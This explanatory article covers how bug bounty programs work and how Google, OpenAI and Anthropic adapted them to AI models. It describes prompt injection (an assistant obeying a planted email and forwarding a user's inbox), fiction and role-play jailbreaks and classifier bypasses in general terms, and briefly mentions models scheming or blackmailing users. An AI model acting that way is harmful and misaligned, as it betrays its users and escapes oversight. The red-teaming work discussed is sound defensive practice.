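# Design of bug bounty programs for frontier AI models

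## What a bug bounty is, and how it reached AI models

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a defined kind of flaw under published rules. Software companies have run such programs for well over a decade, mostly to learn about security vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let someone read data, take over accounts or run code without permission. A program that pays for reports of these is called a security bounty. Some companies also run a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports but doesn't pay for them.

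Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have adopted bug bounties. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google all pay for reports of ordinary security flaws. Each also pays for some flaws that a software engineer in 2010 would not have recognized as bugs, such as an assistant obeying instructions hidden in someone else's web page. In addition, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for ways to get a model to answer questions it should refuse. The rules for these programs come from software bug bounties, so it helps to start with an ordinary software bug report.

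### One report, from scope to disclosure

In January 2024 GitLab, whose software programmers use to store and review code, patched a flaw in its password-reset function that let an attacker take over another person's account without the victim clicking on anything. *GitLab fixed a critical zero-click account hijacking flaw* (Paganini, 2024) lists its severity score as 10, the maximum. GitLab credited the discovery to a user called asterion04, who SC Magazine noted had reported it through the company's bounty program on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programs for many companies. GitLab also publishes *HackerOne Process*, the handbook page its security staff work from, so it is unusually easy to trace how a report like this one is handled.

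A developer starts a bug bounty by publishing a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google's long-running web program covers, in principle, every Google-owned web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data. It excludes sites that vendors operate under Google's brand, because Google cannot authorize anyone to attack a vendor's machines. It also excludes companies that Google bought less than six months ago. Other exclusions reflect judgments about what counts as a flaw. Google typically does not pay for a bug that hurts only people with outdated browsers, or one that works only if the victim does something very unlikely. Google also limits how people may search for flaws, and tells them to attack only accounts they own.

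A finder who suspects a flaw then has to demonstrate it with a proof of concept, a small working example that triggers the flaw. HackerOne (2025) advises finders to begin a report with a short summary, list every step needed to reproduce the problem, and explain what an attacker would gain. If GitLab's security staff cannot reproduce a flaw, the product engineers who have to fix it probably cannot either, and they will struggle to find the cause or check that a fix has worked. GitLab's staff write their own test code instead of running the finder's, in case the finder's is malicious.

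The next step is triage, which means checking, reproducing, ranking and routing incoming reports. At GitLab, HackerOne staff read each report first. They try to reproduce the flaw, ask the finder for any missing information, and forward the reports that pass these checks. GitLab's engineers usually accept HackerOne's assessment, but they review the report again when the impact is unclear or the severity is hard to judge. Many reports go no further than triage because they describe a feature that works as intended, fall outside the scope, or are true but call for no action.

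Others are duplicates, which describe a flaw that someone else has already reported. To find them, GitLab's staff search both earlier HackerOne reports and the company's own list of known problems. Google pays only the first person to alert it to a previously unknown flaw, so a finder can do weeks of correct work and earn nothing if someone else reported the flaw a day earlier. GitLab pays the second finder in two cases. If the second report demonstrates a more serious consequence than the first, the second finder gets the difference between the two awards. If GitLab realizes from the second report that it wrongly dismissed the first, it reopens the first and rewards the second finder as well.

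An engineer assigns a severity rating to each report that is valid, original and in scope. Most of the industry uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions cover whether the attacker can work over the network, whether the attack is difficult, whether it requires an account or some action by the victim, and how much the victim loses in confidentiality, integrity (whether anyone has tampered with the data) and availability. GitLab's handbook gives the example of an attack over the network that is hard to carry out, needs neither an account nor the victim's help, and causes a small loss of confidentiality and availability. CVSS scores this attack 4.8, in the medium band. At GitLab a second person checks each score, since the score largely decides the payment.

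For a flaw of medium severity or above, GitLab can pay the finder part of the award at triage and the rest once the fix ships. One colleague must approve the award for a low or medium flaw, and two for a high or critical one. If 30 days pass after triage without a confirmed fix, GitLab may pay the approved award anyway, so that the finder does not have to wait on an engineering schedule they don't control.

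GitLab makes a serious vulnerability public in two steps. It announces the flaw when it releases the patch, with a number from the CVE list, the public register of known flaws (the password-reset flaw is CVE-2023-7028). It publishes its detailed internal record 90 days later. The delay matters because many customers run GitLab on their own machines and have to install the patch themselves. GitLab had warned them that the password-reset patch was coming. It detected no attacks on the service it hosted, but customers with their own copies had to search their own logs. Giving the developer time to fix a flaw before it becomes public is called coordinated disclosure, and most programs make it a condition of payment.

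### What the developer, the finder and the platform gain

A bug bounty mainly helps developers by getting more people to look for bugs, in more places, than any company employs. Mein (2012), in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research*, recalled that most colleagues at Google expected around 10 valid reports in the first week of its program. They got 43. By early 2012, more than 200 people had reported over 1,100 legitimate issues, of which 730 qualified for a reward. The vast majority of the early reporters had never sent Google a bug before it offered rewards. About half of the rewarded bugs were in software from some 50 companies that Google had acquired, which its own engineers probably knew least well. These are Google's figures about its own program, and they don't include an estimate of what its staff would have found without help. Still, the jump in first-time reporters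 is hard to explain without the offer of money.

The finder gets money, public credit and, on a platform, a track record. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds 7 points to the finder's reputation, one that the developer closes as invalid subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. Counting only fixed and invalid reports, a finder needs about 42% to lead to fixes to avoid losing points overall, which discourages people from sending in every hunch. The finder also carries most of the risk. They work unpaid until someone accepts the report, and Google reserves the right to cancel its program at any time and to decide at its sole discretion whether to pay.

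Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd give developers access to a crowd of registered finders and screen their reports, because open invitations attract many poor ones. Bugcrowd manages submissions and rewards for OpenAI's security bounty. HackerOne advertised in 2025 that more than 45 analysts handled over 4,000 reports a week. If both numbers are right, that is close to 90 reports per analyst per week, which would help explain why the company teaches finders to write short, reproducible reports. By then its analysts were already using an AI assistant to summarize reports, and HackerOne planned to let the assistant make many of the decisions about which reports were invalid or duplicates.

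All three parties depend on the flaw being specific enough that a stranger can reproduce it, a search can match it against earlier reports, and an engineer can repair it. Each of these is harder with AI models.

### Models, safeguards and two kinds of attack

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Examples from 2026 include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each is built around a large language model, a program whose behavior comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training on enormous quantities of text. Developers don't write the model's answers in advance, and no single line of code determines whether it will say a particular thing.

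People normally use a model through a product built around it. In a chat product the model only writes replies, while in an agent it also acts. ChatGPT agent, the subject of OpenAI's first biology bounty, could operate a web browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's files through connections to services such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Attackers can gain more by taking control of a product that can do more on its user's behalf.

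Developers guard models against misuse in layers. The first is refusal training, a part of safety training in which the developer trains the model further on harmful requests until it tends to decline them. This changes the model's weights, so the tendency is part of the model itself, but asking in an unusual way can still get around it.

A second layer is the classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Anthropic says the classifiers meant to keep Fable 5 from being used in cyberattacks sort requests into four groups. They should block everything in the first group, which includes writing ransomware. The second group is high-risk work that both attackers and professional defenders do, including hunting for bug bounties. The classifiers block this work too, until Anthropic has better ways of telling who is asking. Many requests in the third, lower-risk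 group get through, though the classifiers still block a large fraction. They should allow the fourth group, which is harmless work such as debugging.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin makes it harder to get a disguised harmful request past the classifiers, but it also annoys more honest users. Anthropic also controls who has access and monitors for misuse after the fact.

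Some of a model's layers of protection can be removed while others stay in place. When Anthropic investigated security incidents during tests of its models' hacking ability in 2026, it explained that the models had run without the usual classifiers and monitoring but with their safety training intact. A finding against "the model" can therefore mean different things depending on which layers were active, so a bounty has to specify which system people are meant to attack.

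A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. The attacker is the user, working in their own account without breaking into anything. If harm follows, it falls on people outside the conversation, perhaps much later. Most jailbreaks work for only one question or topic. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because someone planning serious harm would need many answers. Each program decides how many answers a technique must unlock to count as universal.

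A prompt injection is text planted by an attacker that an AI system reads and obeys, against its user's interest. For example, a user might ask an assistant to sort their inbox, and one message might tell the assistant to forward private documents to a stranger. If the assistant complies, it harms a user who did nothing wrong.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking because both consist of feeding words to a model. The techniques also overlap, since a planted instruction may have to get past refusal training too. The difference matters for a bounty because prompt injection resembles a classic security flaw, with an attacker and a victim who loses something, while a jailbreak bypasses the developer's restrictions without a separate victim. Google (2023) used this distinction to set the scope of its AI bounty. It included injections that a victim cannot see and that change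 the victim's account, but excluded getting a product to produce forbidden content in one's own session.

A similar split separates security flaws from the broader harms that a safety bounty covers. Google paid for reports of such harms in software before it paid for AI flaws. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a vulnerability, a loophole that someone must close, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature. A form for inviting friends by email may work exactly as its programmers intended and still let a spammer send a million invitations. Because the form is useful, the remedy is to keep it and add a protection, such as a limit on how many invitations one account can send. Many AI harms also arise from useful features. For example, the ability to send email makes an agent useful to its user but dangerous if someone else controls it.

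### From Google's web program to jailbreak bounties

Google announced its web program on 1 November 2010. The program extended Google's bounty for the Chrome browser, started earlier that year, to sites including YouTube (Prince, 2010, *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications*). It has run ever since.

OpenAI opened its security bounty on 11 April 2023, less than five months after releasing ChatGPT. The program asked for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems and was a software bounty in almost every respect (OpenAI, 2023). *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) listed authentication, payments and plug-ins among the targets, and counted more than 500 sign-ups and 14 identified vulnerabilities within about a day. Most of those who signed up had presumably come to test the model's responses, but the program's page, as quoted by TechTarget, put the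 content of prompts and responses strictly out of scope unless it had a further, verifiable effect on security.

On 26 October 2023 Google extended its reward programs to generative AI. It had recently joined other companies in making voluntary commitments at the White House to help outsiders find flaws in AI systems. Richardson and Hansen (2023) argued in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that outside researchers find some of the biggest vulnerabilities. The new scope table covered prompt injection, extraction of sensitive training data, tampering with a model, and theft of a model's weights, most of which were new kinds of attack that caused familiar kinds of loss.

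In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic offered to pay for jailbreaks themselves. It already had an invitation-only program on HackerOne for safety problems in its released models. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a new one, with applications due by 16 August, that gave selected participants early access to a safeguard system the company had not yet deployed. The program would pay for universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity. Paying people to break a system before release is closer to a commissioned test than to GitLab's open invitation. Anthropic ran a follow-up program the next year with another unreleased system, and has since added a continuing program on HackerOne for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards on its deployed models.

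OpenAI then began offering bounties for biological risks. On 17 July 2025, the day it published ChatGPT agent's system card, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to find a single prompt that would get the agent to answer ten forbidden questions about biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same kind of challenge for GPT‑5 on 5 September. After a further round for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) made the series a continuing private program on 9 July 2026, starting with GPT-5.6.

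Google launched a separate bug bounty program for AI flaws in October 2025, announcing it in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Its abuse program had covered these flaws until then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* listed harmful actions by AI products, leaks of sensitive data and model theft among the qualifying findings. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google combined its rewards for abuse and security issues into a single table and excluded jailbreaks.

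On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The first risk it lists is agents being hijacked by planted text. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, which is sensible because a finding could often belong to either. This program excludes jailbreaks too, for reasons that date back to software bug bounties.

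By 7 May 2026, Anthropic had closed its unpaid disclosure program to new reports and moved them to a bug bounty on HackerOne (Anthropic, 2026). In July it opened a HackerOne program for techniques that get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Alongside it, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for such jailbreaks, which had no severity standard as established as CVSS.

The table groups these programs by what they pay for. Google's two AI programs fall under both security and safety, because Google pays for both under one set of rules.

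| Kind | Program | Start | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Google's web program | November 2010 | Flaws that expose or alter users' data in Google's web services |
| Security | OpenAI's security bounty | April 2023 | Flaws in OpenAI's software and infrastructure, such as faulty authentication |
| Security | Anthropic's bug bounty | Took over from the unpaid program by May 2026 | Security vulnerabilities of the kind its disclosure program used to receive |
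| Security and safety | Google's extension to generative AI | October 2023 | Attacks on AI features that harm a victim or extract secrets |
| Security and safety | Google's separate AI program | October 2025 | Harmful actions, data leaks and model theft through AI products |
| Safety | OpenAI's safety bounty | March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other abuse that need not involve a security flaw |
| Jailbreak | Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | 2024 | Universal jailbreaks of safeguards not yet released |
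| Jailbreak | OpenAI's biology bounties | July 2025 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed set of biology and chemistry questions |
| Jailbreak | Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program | July 2026 | Techniques that get past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks |

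## Why many programs refuse to pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from its security bounty when it opened the program in April 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted its explanation that model safety problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research. The program's Bugcrowd page still carried that explanation in November 2025. On that page, OpenAI says it won't pay for getting a model to say bad things, explain how to do bad things or write malicious code. It asks people to report these through a separate form so that its researchers can use them to improve the model.

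The refusal mostly applies to payment. OpenAI still promises safe harbor (it won't sue or ban testers who follow the rules) to both people who study model behavior and those who look for software flaws. It also says it may reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases.

Most AI companies with a written position on jailbreaks take a similar one. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. They found that 96 had no reporting channel and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Where policies did address AI, they put jailbreaks in scope 27% of the time, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) 17%, harmful output 45%, prompt injection 71%, and flaws defined by an ordinary security goal 91%. Some companies therefore seem more willing to accept reports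 of harmful output than of the jailbreaks that produce it. Being in scope doesn't always mean being paid, since some of these policies belong to unpaid disclosure programs.

Google has given the fullest reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, its review of the first year after it extended its rewards to generative AI. Researchers had kept asking the company to pay for jailbreaks. Google replied that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person using it, which makes its impact on users hard to assess. Only the first person to report a problem is rewarded, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any given model, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

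Google accepted that jailbreaks do real damage, and it planned grants for selected researchers to work out how to rate them and recognize duplicates. But when it launched a separate program for AI flaws in October 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks and gave a broader reason. According to SecurityWeek, Google said a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

Some of these arguments hold up much better than others.

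### Harm outside the tester's own session

A company that pays for security flaws has good reason to consider whether a flaw has a victim. Someone who makes their own browser display a fake bank balance hasn't attacked anyone. Similarly, someone who coaxes a chatbot into swearing has got what they asked for, and it's hard to see why a company should pay them for it. OpenAI's 2026 safety bounty excludes, for example, jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could easily find with a search engine.

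If a user gets a model to help them make a nerve agent, the jailbreak stays within their own session and would score zero on CVSS, because no computer system is harmed. But the people at risk are outside that session, so we can infer very little about how much harm a jailbreak could do from the fact that it stays within one session.

In 2018 Google formally invited reports of ways to bypass its systems for preventing abuse, fraud and spam. It had already rewarded some such reports over the previous two years. Its examples included getting around restrictions on sharing content and buying things from Google without paying (Google, 2018). A person can do either from their own account. A jailbreak that gets past a classifier is much like these, since it also defeats a system meant to prevent misuse.

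Google could reply that it can count spam messages and stolen goods, whereas a jailbreak produces text. How much harm the text does depends on what the reader does next and whether they could have found the same information elsewhere. For this reason, Google (2023) excluded answers to harmful questions when those answers are already available online. Judging whether an answer about a weapon gives meaningful help takes a specialist, and few bounty programs have one reading reports. But developers already have to decide which content is dangerous in order to train their classifiers, and they could use the same decisions to set the scope of a bounty. The own-session argument is a good reason not to pay for rude jokes, false statements and public information, but a bad reason not to pay for help with weapons.

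### When two jailbreaks are the same jailbreak

Google's most practical objection is that jailbreak reports are hard to deduplicate, and the problem is harder than it first appears. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 for each new jailbreak, and three testers get its model to answer the same forbidden question. Ana reports that the model answers if she presents the question as research for a novel. Ben and then Chloe report the same pretense, each in different words. The developer owes $3,000 if it counts each wording as a new jailbreak, but only $1,000 if it counts the pretense.

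| What the developer counts | New findings | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Three | Ana, Ben and Chloe, $1,000 each |
| Techniques | One | Ana only |
| Root causes | One, or none | Ana, or nobody if the developer already knew that fiction weakens the model's refusals |

Paying per prompt would be unworkable. A tester could earn another $1,000 by changing a few words, and could use a language model to produce hundreds of versions in an afternoon, most of which would provide no new information.

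Counting techniques is closer to what people usually mean by "a jailbreak", and it gives a sensible result here. But the count becomes ambiguous when a fourth tester, Dev, sets the question inside a role-playing game. One engineer might call this the same technique, since both rely on make-believe. Another might call it a different technique, since the model has to play a character over many turns. Whether Dev receives $1,000 depends on which engineer reads his report.

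Software triage tends to group reports by root cause. If two buttons crash a program because both rely on one faulty function, the second report is a duplicate. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a faulty function. The cause may be that refusal training didn't prepare the model for that sort of request, which is true of almost every jailbreak. A developer that applied the root-cause rule strictly could pay for one jailbreak and reject every later one as a duplicate.

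One way to identify duplicates is for the developer to change its safeguards so that Ana's prompt no longer works, then try the others. If Ben's and Chloe's prompts fail too, they were duplicates. If Dev's still works, it's a new finding. This avoids having to agree on a taxonomy of tricks, but it makes the testers' pay depend on how well the engineers did their job. If a crude filter catches only Ana's exact wording, Ben's and Chloe's prompts count as new findings, while a thorough repair might make even Dev's a duplicate. Testers also don't know whether they'll be paid until the repair is done.

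Software bug bounty programs have long used imperfect rules for duplicate reports. GitLab, for example, pays a second finder the difference in bounty when their report shows a more serious consequence. The deduplication problem therefore looks like a reason to choose a rule carefully and publish it, though it adds to the cost of handling each report, and that cost could be large for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

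A jailbreak that is new to one company may already have been reported to another, because a technique that works on one developer's model often works on others. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. It found that companies and databases don't share the reports they receive by default, so someone who finds a widely shared flaw has to report it to each affected developer on a different form. The forms vary from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send one standardized report to several recipients. If developers adopted something like it, they could at least see when they had received reports of the same jailbreak.

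### What a fix means for a classifier

Any model may well have infinitely many jailbreaks, but software doesn't seem to run out of flaws either. Google (2025) reported that it received 337 unique, valid security bugs in its Chrome browser during 2024, about fourteen years after it first offered money for them, and paid 137 researchers $3.4 million. Across all its programs, Google paid more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40% more than the year before (*VRP 2025 Year in Review*). These numbers don't prove that the supply is endless, because programmers keep adding code with new mistakes and Google has widened its programs over time. Still, nobody argues that Google should close the Chrome program because more bugs are coming.

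The stronger objection is that paying for a jailbreak report may buy the developer little security. When Google patches a bug in Chrome, the bug is gone, and an engineer can confirm this by running the original proof of concept against the new version. If a model has infinitely many jailbreaks, fixing one still leaves attackers with infinitely many others.

That argument isn't decisive for developers that use a classifier, because they don't have to fix jailbreaks one at a time. A developer can take a reported jailbreak, write or generate many variations of it, label them as harmful and add them to the classifier's training examples. After retraining, the classifier should block the reported prompt and an unknown number of similar ones, including some that nobody has thought of yet. It may also block more innocent requests, so the developer has to test it on ordinary traffic. Retraining can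 also change how it classifies other prompts, so the developer has to check that old jailbreaks are still blocked.

After a fix of this kind, nobody can list which holes the developer has closed. The developer can measure how often known attacks succeed, how many harmless requests the classifier now refuses, and how long skilled testers take to find another way in. A fix that shows up only as changes in these measurements is less satisfying than a patch, but it can be more useful, because a patch for one bug usually does nothing about other kinds of bugs.

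Google pays for something similar in Chrome. Its highest Chrome reward in 2024, $100,115, went to a researcher who bypassed MiraclePtr, a defense that makes a whole class of memory errors harder to exploit. Google also began paying for escapes from a sandbox around Chrome's JavaScript engine while it was still working toward treating the sandbox as a security boundary. Both rewards were for showing where a general defense fails, which a tester also does by defeating a classifier. The older abuse program worked similarly. Google said in 2018 that valid reports there tended to lead to changes in a product's code rather than the removal of individual pieces of abusive content. The comparable fix for a jailbreak is to retrain the classifier rather than block a single prompt.

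OpenAI's 2023 argument that fixing jailbreaks takes "substantial research" looks weaker now. That description is fair when a model's only protection is its own refusal training, because every repair means training the model further. A separate classifier gives engineers a smaller part that they can retrain and replace. Even so, a jailbreak that works because of something deep in how the model was trained may stay unfixed for months, and OpenAI would have to pay for it long before it could fix it.

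### Whether a bounty is the wrong format

Google's 2025 explanation for excluding jailbreaks was partly circular. Google said that the main goal of its reward program is to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse issues, which describes the program's scope more than it defends it. A better argument comes from the alternative Google offers, which is to report jailbreaks through the feedback function inside each product and include the model, the context and other metadata. Google had previously found that even a well-written report with a clear video was sometimes not enough for its staff to reproduce a problem, because related models behave differently and the same model can change from one week to the next. Recording the exact model and context removes some of that difficulty. Feedback buttons also suit large numbers of small complaints, which a company can study for patterns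 without explaining to each person why it won't pay them.

Feedback buttons don't give people a reason to work hard. Most of the people who sent bugs to Google in the early days of its web program had never done so before it offered money. But many people look for jailbreaks for free. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many already do it for entertainment and share the results on Twitter. According to Longpre and colleagues, even experienced AI researchers struggle to find reporting channels and tell them apart, so many jailbreaks end up on social media, some of them posted irresponsibly.

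A developer gets a steady supply of casual jailbreaks whether or not it pays. Paying would mostly add patient work by people with rare skills, on the few subjects where a successful jailbreak could get someone killed. This is a reason to pay for jailbreaks on those subjects and collect the rest through the feedback button.

### Bias, hallucination and misaligned behavior

Some AI failures need no attacker. A model can treat one group of people worse than another, invent a legal case, or mislead its user even when everyone involved is using it as intended. Longpre and colleagues cover these failures by defining a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a written or implied policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require that anyone meant harm or that harm has already happened.

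Piao and colleagues compared the kinds of reports that AI companies accept with 320 incidents from a public database that involved companies in their sample. Companies and academic researchers focused mostly on technical vulnerabilities, but most of the incidents concerned content safety, the broad category that companies are most reluctant to accept.

The best-known bounty for such failures was Twitter's, in the summer of 2021. Twitter had been automatically cropping photographs around the point where a model predicted people would look first. Users complained in October 2020 that the model treated people unequally, and Twitter's own study, published the following spring, found racial and gender bias. The company started to abandon the technique in May 2021. On 30 July it gave outsiders the model and its code and asked them to find further harms.

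Deciding how to score the entries was the hardest part. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told Tech Brew in *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) that researchers had done a lot to classify harms but very little to break them into separate items and give each a value. Her team wrote a rubric that considered the type of harm (stereotyping or psychological harm, for example), how much damage it did and how many users it affected. A judge can assess all of these without imagining an attacker. Twitter wrote in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that it gave different types of harm different numbers of points to draw attention to representational harms, which concern how a system portrays a group and which earlier research had tended to neglect. The judges also graded each entrant's written case for why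 the problem mattered.

Four judges awarded $7,000 in total. The winner received $3,500 for altering pictures of faces to show that the model favored slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The runner-up received $1,000 for showing that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in a group, which partly confirmed the winner's result about age. The third prize, $500, went to an analysis of memes showing that the model favored English over Arabic script. Two special prizes of $1,000 each went to a finding that the model favored emojis with lighter skin and to a simple way of avoiding the crop.

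Twitter avoided two problems of a standing bounty. It didn't have to decide whether entries were duplicates, because it ranked them against each other, and an overlapping finding could still win a prize if it was good enough. It also didn't have to repair the model, because it was already moving away from automatic cropping. A repair would have been difficult, since Twitter traced many of the biases to the human eye-movement data used to train the model. A company that ran the same kind of contest on a model it still depended on would be taking a much bigger risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the openness of the experiment but judged that it fell far short of addressing the harms that biased algorithms cause.

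Academic proposals from the same period were enthusiastic about the idea but cautious about the details. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) proposed bounties for bias and safety flaws in released systems. It noted that much of what the public knew about harm from AI came from academics and journalists who had little access to the systems and were often on hostile terms with the developers. It added that bounties shouldn't shift the burden of finding such problems away from developers, who should also spend more on finding them before release.

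The most detailed study came from the Algorithmic Justice League, which researches and campaigns on harms from AI. *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway et al., January 2022) drew on interviews with people who had run security bounties. It argues that a bounty is useful only to an organization with a "digestive system", meaning people and procedures that can assess a report, rank it and act on it. Companies have spent decades building this for security bugs, but few had anything like it for bias. The study also raises concerns about pay, which in security bounties can be uncertain or nothing at all, and about who takes part. It argues that a program for algorithmic harms has to recruit people from affected communities as well as programmers. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study of harms to queer people, argues that company audits rarely draw on the knowledge of the communities concerned,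 and that bias bounties are one way for those communities to help identify and assess the harm.

Algorithmic Justice League researchers found that bounty platforms depend on the companies that pay them, and that these companies usually have the right to keep a report secret. Smith's (2022) summary of the study, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, includes a guarantee of some form of public disclosure among its recommendations. Disclosure matters more for bias than for most software bugs. A company can protect its customers by quietly fixing a password-reset flaw, but people whom a model has already treated unfairly may need to know about the bias to do anything about what happened to them.

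Hallucinations are a different problem because everyone already knows about them. A report of one more invented fact gives a developer almost no information that it couldn't get from its own tests. OpenAI has another reason to exclude them from its security bounty, which is that a tester can easily mistake a hallucination for a real breach. Its examples include a model pretending to reveal secrets and pretending to be a computer that runs code. The Effective Altruism Forum post accepts that companies needn't pay for hallucinations yet, but argues that they should start once models hallucinate so rarely that internal tests no longer find new cases. This seems right, because reports would then tell developers something new.

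Misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended, is the hardest of the three to turn into a bounty. The forum post proposes paying for any harmful scheming, such as a model blackmailing its user. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that Google excludes alignment issues from its AI program and sends them to in-product feedback. OpenAI's safety bounty covers some of these cases, because it accepts harmful actions by an agent even when no outsider has hijacked it, if the harm is plausible and material. It is hard to separate what the model did from what the tester set up. A tester could write an elaborate scenario that practically instructs the model to commit blackmail, then report that it did. A developer would want evidence that the model behaves this way without so much encouragement, and one conversation can't provide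 that. If the model only talks about deceiving someone, it's even harder to say what the developer would be paying for.

### Where the exclusion stands in late 2026

Google still doesn't pay for jailbreaks. A forum post comparing three companies in 2026 found that Google also refused to pay for hallucinations and for content that violates its policies. Google doesn't even pay for a prompt injection if it only changes what the assistant says in the attacker's own session.

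OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from both of its public programs but pays for them in private ones. When it announced its safety bounty in March 2026, it invited readers to apply to the private programs. Anthropic also keeps its jailbreak programs separate from its program for ordinary security flaws.

The private programs address most of these objections by paying for a narrower set of jailbreaks. OpenAI picks questions whose answers could hurt people outside the session, so it doesn't have to assess the impact of replies that are merely rude. It requires one technique that works on all the questions, so few reports succeed and there are fewer to compare. It also chooses who can enter, so its staff don't have to sort through thousands of submissions from strangers. The supply of jailbreaks is still unlimited, but OpenAI learns something about a safeguard it cares about from each one it pays for.

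OpenAI's public safety bounty has an exception for people who haven't been invited or whose jailbreak concerns some other subject. It may pay, case by case, for a flaw outside its list if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI also used the word "discrete" in its 2023 explanation, and that requirement still rules out most jailbreaks. Read literally, the phrase "user harm" does too, since the victims of a weapon may never have used ChatGPT.

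## When a harmful action by an AI product counts as a finding

If an AI assistant follows instructions in an email planted by an attacker and forwards its user's whole inbox to a stranger, that is among the clearest findings a safety bounty can receive. The user did nothing wrong and suffers a serious loss, and the developer can change the product so that the same attack no longer works.

OpenAI and Google have much the same requirements for a finding. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, a finding in OpenAI's safety bounty must be a design or implementation issue in an active product that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm, and there must be a clear set of steps that would address it. Google's older abuse program also requires "a design or implementation issue" that could lead to significant harm. The wording is close enough that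 OpenAI may well have borrowed it.

Google Maps provides a good example of a design issue. Google will pay for a technique that changes a listing's rating by submitting large numbers of fake reviews undetected by Google's abuse systems. It won't pay for a report that a particular restaurant seems to have fake reviews, since deleting them wouldn't stop other restaurants from doing the same. OpenAI similarly says that it pays for bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A report that an agent should be more careful with email is a request for a general improvement, while a report that the agent treats text in a received email as if its user had typed it describes a problem an engineer can work on.

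The victim condition excludes reports in which the only person affected is the one who typed the prompt. The victim doesn't have to be a customer. If someone steals a model, the victim is the company that built it. A test shouldn't have a real victim, so the tester acts as both attacker and victim by attacking an account they own.

Other companies exclude AI flaws for similar reasons. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) counted the explanations that companies gave. The most common were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight times), that the model was behaving as expected (seven), that nobody could reliably reproduce the flaw (five), that the risk was low (four) and that the company couldn't patch it (two). No company excluded flaws it defined as unauthorized access to data, presumably because these have an obvious victim.

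### Google's categories and product tiers

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's AI program covers flaws in which interacting with a language model or other generative AI system is an integral part of the problem. A data leak on a Gemini web page caused by an ordinary coding mistake falls under Google's other programs. People who report a flaw must verify it themselves and describe the threat in plain language.

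The program has eight categories, labeled S1, S2 and A1 to A6 according to TechRadar. The table's descriptions follow SecurityWeek's, with short names added for convenience.

| Category | What the attack does | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data | The user |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | The user |
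| Phishing enablement | Plants web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that a user wrote it | Anyone who trusts the page |
| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | Google |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | The user, in later sessions |
| Other data exfiltration | Gets data out, presumably of a less sensitive kind | The owner of the data |
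| Unauthorized use | Turns on server-side features without permission | Google |
| Denial of service | Persistently stops the product from working | Its users |

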